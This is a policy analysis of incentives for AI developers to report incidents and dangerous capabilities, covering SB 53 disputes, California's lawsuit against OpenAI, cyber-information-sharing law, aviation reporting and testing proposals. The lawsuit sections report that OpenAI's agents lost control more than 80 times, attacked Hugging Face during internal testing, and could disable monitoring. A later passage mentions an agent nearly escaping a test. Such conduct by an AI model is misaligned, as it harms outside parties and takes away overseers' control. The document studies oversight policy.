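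The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reviewed companies' public commitments in documents dated up to October 2025. It found no published framework for reporting serious incidents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Only two of the five had promised to notify a government about dangerous models. Anthropic said it would tell a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level requires. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety and sharing would help. Under that wording, Google decides whether the risk is material and whether sharing would help.

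Four of the five companies, all except xAI, had agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities with each other through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The review found few details about how they used the agreement.

The review is better evidence of how little these companies would promise when no law required it than of whether they hid incidents. SB 53 had not yet taken effect. A company can also lack a public framework without having hidden an incident, and OpenAI told the institute that it had internal plans for responding to incidents.

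After SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, repeatedly accused OpenAI of breaking it. The first accusation concerned safeguards rather than disclosure. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework promised protections against deception and sabotage for models with high cyber risk, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" another capability, but accepted that its framework was ambiguous.

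In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, under which it would give each new model a risk level from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to a Romanian report, Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*.

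OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and says the newer one explains how its practices fit legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the older framework does not assess loss of control separately. The attack on Hugging Face made OpenAI look worst in that category, but the omission began with the June preview, before the attack, and could easily have resulted from running two overlapping systems.

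OpenAI would face at most $3 million in fines for three violations. The dispute may have a larger effect on what developers write. SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own promises, so a cautious company will make fewer of them or word them loosely.

#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing practices and the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own statement to Bonta's office that it lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta then described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents".

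Bonta also cited OpenAI's published findings that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He nevertheless accused the company of a "lack of transparency". His office said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about similar attacks, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI called its response to the attack "extensive and transparent" and said the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory faces.

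California bases both its claims on general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 in total. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, could cost far more.

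OpenAI's openness probably did not cause the lawsuit, because Hugging Face had made the attack public and the state was already investigating. But the 80 cases made the attack look like part of a pattern. Another developer with similar incidents may decide not to count them, or to answer only when an investigator asks. Limited answers also draw pressure from officials, though. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that the attorney general had joined a coalition pressing OpenAI for more information.

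### Limits on how officials use a report

A use restriction is meant to prevent this by barring officials from using a report against the company that made it. The main American example is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share signs of cyberattacks, software flaws and defensive measures with the government and each other. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists its protections, including an exemption from antitrust law, confidential treatment of commercial information and preservation of legal privilege. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* adds that the Act limits the use of shared information for regulation.

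Under the Act, federal, state and local governments may not use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities, for example through enforcement action. But agencies with powers over cybersecurity may use it when they write new rules. A developer that mainly fears its disclosures will lead to new rules for the industry would therefore gain little from the Act.

The Act would also cover only part of what AI developers know. It probably applies to a flaw that a model found in a bank's software, and perhaps to a jailbreak, but not to a test showing that a model can help design a pathogen.

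The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has a mixed record. The Department of Homeland Security sent companies 12 million threat indicators and defensive measures in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025). Those figures don't cover what companies told the government. The department's inspector general later found that the number of indicators shared through its automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The law had not changed, so legal protection evidently wasn't enough to keep people sharing.

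The law lapsed in October 2025 during a government shutdown. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the lapse seemed to have a limited effect on sharing. Companies may care less about the protections than their lobbyists claim, or they may have expected Congress to renew the law retroactively, as Congress did in February 2026 after a second brief lapse.

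Congress has since extended the Act to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to protect free speech, as the main obstacle to a long-term renewal. Industry groups warn that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws with AI. Information shared before the Act expires would stay protected, so a lapse would mainly discourage new sharing.

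The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. It also restricts how the reports can be used. Governments generally can't take enforcement action based solely on a report, and nobody can use it as evidence in court. The duty to report doesn't apply until the federal cybersecurity agency finishes its detailed rule. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that four years after the law passed, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The law therefore has no track record yet.

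If a similar law had covered OpenAI's 80 cases, California could not have based its lawsuit on the reports alone. It could still have sued over the Hugging Face attack, quoted OpenAI's published research and demanded the company's internal logs. The law would therefore have protected OpenAI most where the reports were the state's only source.

### Removing the names

Aviation has the best-known system for encouraging people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

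The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the programme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report, call the reporter if they need to know more, then remove names and other identifying details. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement. It also waives penalties for a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days and has had no other violation in five years. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

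The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and has received around 100,000 a year recently, for a total of more than two million. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Some pilots file mainly to get the waiver, and nobody can calculate how common a problem is from voluntary reports. But investigators can learn about dangerous procedures before anyone dies, and the FAA gives up only the chance to punish mistakes it would often never have discovered.

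Frontier AI companies would be much harder to keep anonymous than pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but, by Khan's count, only roughly five frontier laboratories. If NASA announced that an unnamed company's agents had attacked a website that hosts AI models, leaving out the name would not protect the company. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers might also identify a developer from the tests it ran. They would remove names only from the versions sent to other developers and outside experts, and would give suitable government bodies the full report. This might protect a developer's reputation, but it would not prevent those government bodies from acting against the developer.

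The aviation model might work better for individual employees than for companies. Large developers employ thousands of people, and an engineer could report a near miss, such as an agent that almost escaped a test, without saying where it happened.

### Safe harbours and staged disclosure

Kolt and colleagues also propose a safe harbour that would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. They suggest environmental and financial regulation as models, and the EPA's audit policy is one example. Since 1995 the agency has waived the punitive part of a fine if a company discovers a violation through its own systematic audit, promptly reports it and fixes it. The company now has 21 days to report the violation and usually 60 days to fix it. The policy excludes repeat violations and violations that cause serious harm, and the EPA can still recover what the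 company saved by breaking the law.

This kind of safe harbour rewards a company for looking for problems, which directly addresses the incentive not to test. It is less useful when the developer fears restrictions rather than fines, because a government can sensibly forgive a developer for testing a model carelessly but can't let it keep selling a dangerous model just because it was honest about the danger.

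A broad safe harbour could also leave victims without compensation. OpenAI itself rejected blanket safe harbours for severe harm in the blueprint for a federal law that Khan analyses. Khan notes that the blueprint leaves open whether following the rules would be a complete defence or only evidence that a company had taken care. Treating compliance as evidence would give a careful developer some protection but wouldn't guarantee that it won a lawsuit.

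Kolt and colleagues propose reducing leaks by giving each recipient only part of the information. The government would receive details of training and deployment, while competing developers and independent experts would learn only about risks, incidents and safeguards. An incident report, for example, would describe how someone misused a model but leave out its architecture and training data. Developers could also send reports on the most dangerous capabilities only to certain agencies. Some information is hard to sort because a method for making a model safer may also make it more capable.

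Several of the paper's writers worked at Google DeepMind or did the research there. The design addresses a developer's worries about rivals better than its worries about the state. The design would send the government descriptions of training methods, which officials seldom need.

The scheme also shares information only with developers that contribute some. A struggling developer would gain a lot from this, but the leader would often give away more than it learned. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest that companies could pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually if they report in good faith. A company that planned to withhold something important could refuse to join, unless participation were compulsory.

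### Telling fewer people, or telling them less

A proposal from June 2024 would create a single government coordinator for reports about dual-use capabilities, which can help both attackers and defenders. It borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a person who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix. Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities to the coordinator, which would check each report and pass it to the agencies best placed to respond. A report that a model could help with cyberattacks might go to the federal cybersecurity agency, which could then protect critical systems before the public learned of the capability.

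For the developer, this replaces several inquiries with one, and it could also reduce leaks. In the earlier illustration, each agency had a 2% chance of leaking per year, so a report held by five agencies had a 9.6% yearly chance of leaking at least once. If only the coordinator and one other agency held the report, the chance would be about 4%. But the coordinator would hold every company's reports, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

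The coordinator would also need a clear definition of a dangerous capability. If the law punished companies for failing to report but left the definition vague, they might send so many minor reports that officials missed the serious ones. Having a single recipient reduces the effort of reporting and the risk of leaks, but that recipient could still propose regulation once it believed a warning.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes telling the public when a developer first observes a major new capability, but not how the developer achieved it. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, wrote the paper. They disagreed about SB 1047, so their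 agreement on this measure suggests that it could attract wide support.

The proposal would protect training methods, but rivals would still learn that the capability was possible, and they might guess which developer had achieved it because there are so few candidates. A public announcement would also put more pressure on officials to regulate than a private report would. The duty depends on a developer's own safety plan and on what it observes, so a company could avoid an announcement by setting a high threshold or not looking closely.

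### Requiring the test

Mandatory testing prevents developers from staying ignorant by not testing. If the regulator is certain that every developer has a result, it will again have reason to suspect those that stay silent. The shares of 31% and 41% in the earlier table would fall to zero. But mandatory testing doesn't reduce the harms of openness. If disclosure still cost $2 million, 40% of developers would want to stay silent, so the law would also have to require them to disclose.

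OpenAI's blueprint, published in June 2026, would eventually require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, before public release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

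Khan objects that OpenAI's version would be weakest when the testers were busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. The deadline is clearly valuable to the developer, because an open-ended wait could hurt it far more than the findings would. A test without a veto resembles the voluntary arrangements that developers already accept. The public would get reliable information but no guarantee that anyone would act on it.

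Testing before public release would also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and at least one of the models involved had not been released. The regular outside assessments in the blueprint would partly address this, because they would cover internal use. But developers would still know more about their models than the testers, and could withhold the techniques that best revealed a dangerous ability. It is easier to require a test by law than to require a developer to help outsiders find the worst result.

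### Candour and the power to act

Barring the government from using companies' disclosures to regulate them encourages companies to speak openly, but it also prevents the government from acting on some of what it learns. Suppose 100 serious incidents occur in a year. Without a bar, officials learn of 40, including 15 they would have discovered without any report. With a bar, they learn of 90 but can act against the developers only in those 15 cases.

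With the bar, officials can warn other companies about all 90 incidents instead of 40, but they can act against developers in only 15 cases instead of 40. With these numbers, the bar does more good unless an action is worth more than twice as much as a warning. In aviation, a warning is often enough, because other pilots want to avoid the same mountain. But an AI developer may keep using a dangerous model because it is profitable, and warning its rivals won't help much then.

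Lawmakers could choose a narrower bar that forbids fines based on a prompt and honest report but lets officials restrict a dangerous model, write general rules and use evidence from other sources. Late or misleading reports would get no protection. California would lose little by adopting this for SB 53, since the law's fines are already small. It would be harder to decide whether to extend the bar to lawsuits under other laws, such as the state's case against OpenAI, where the possible penalties are large enough to affect what a company says.
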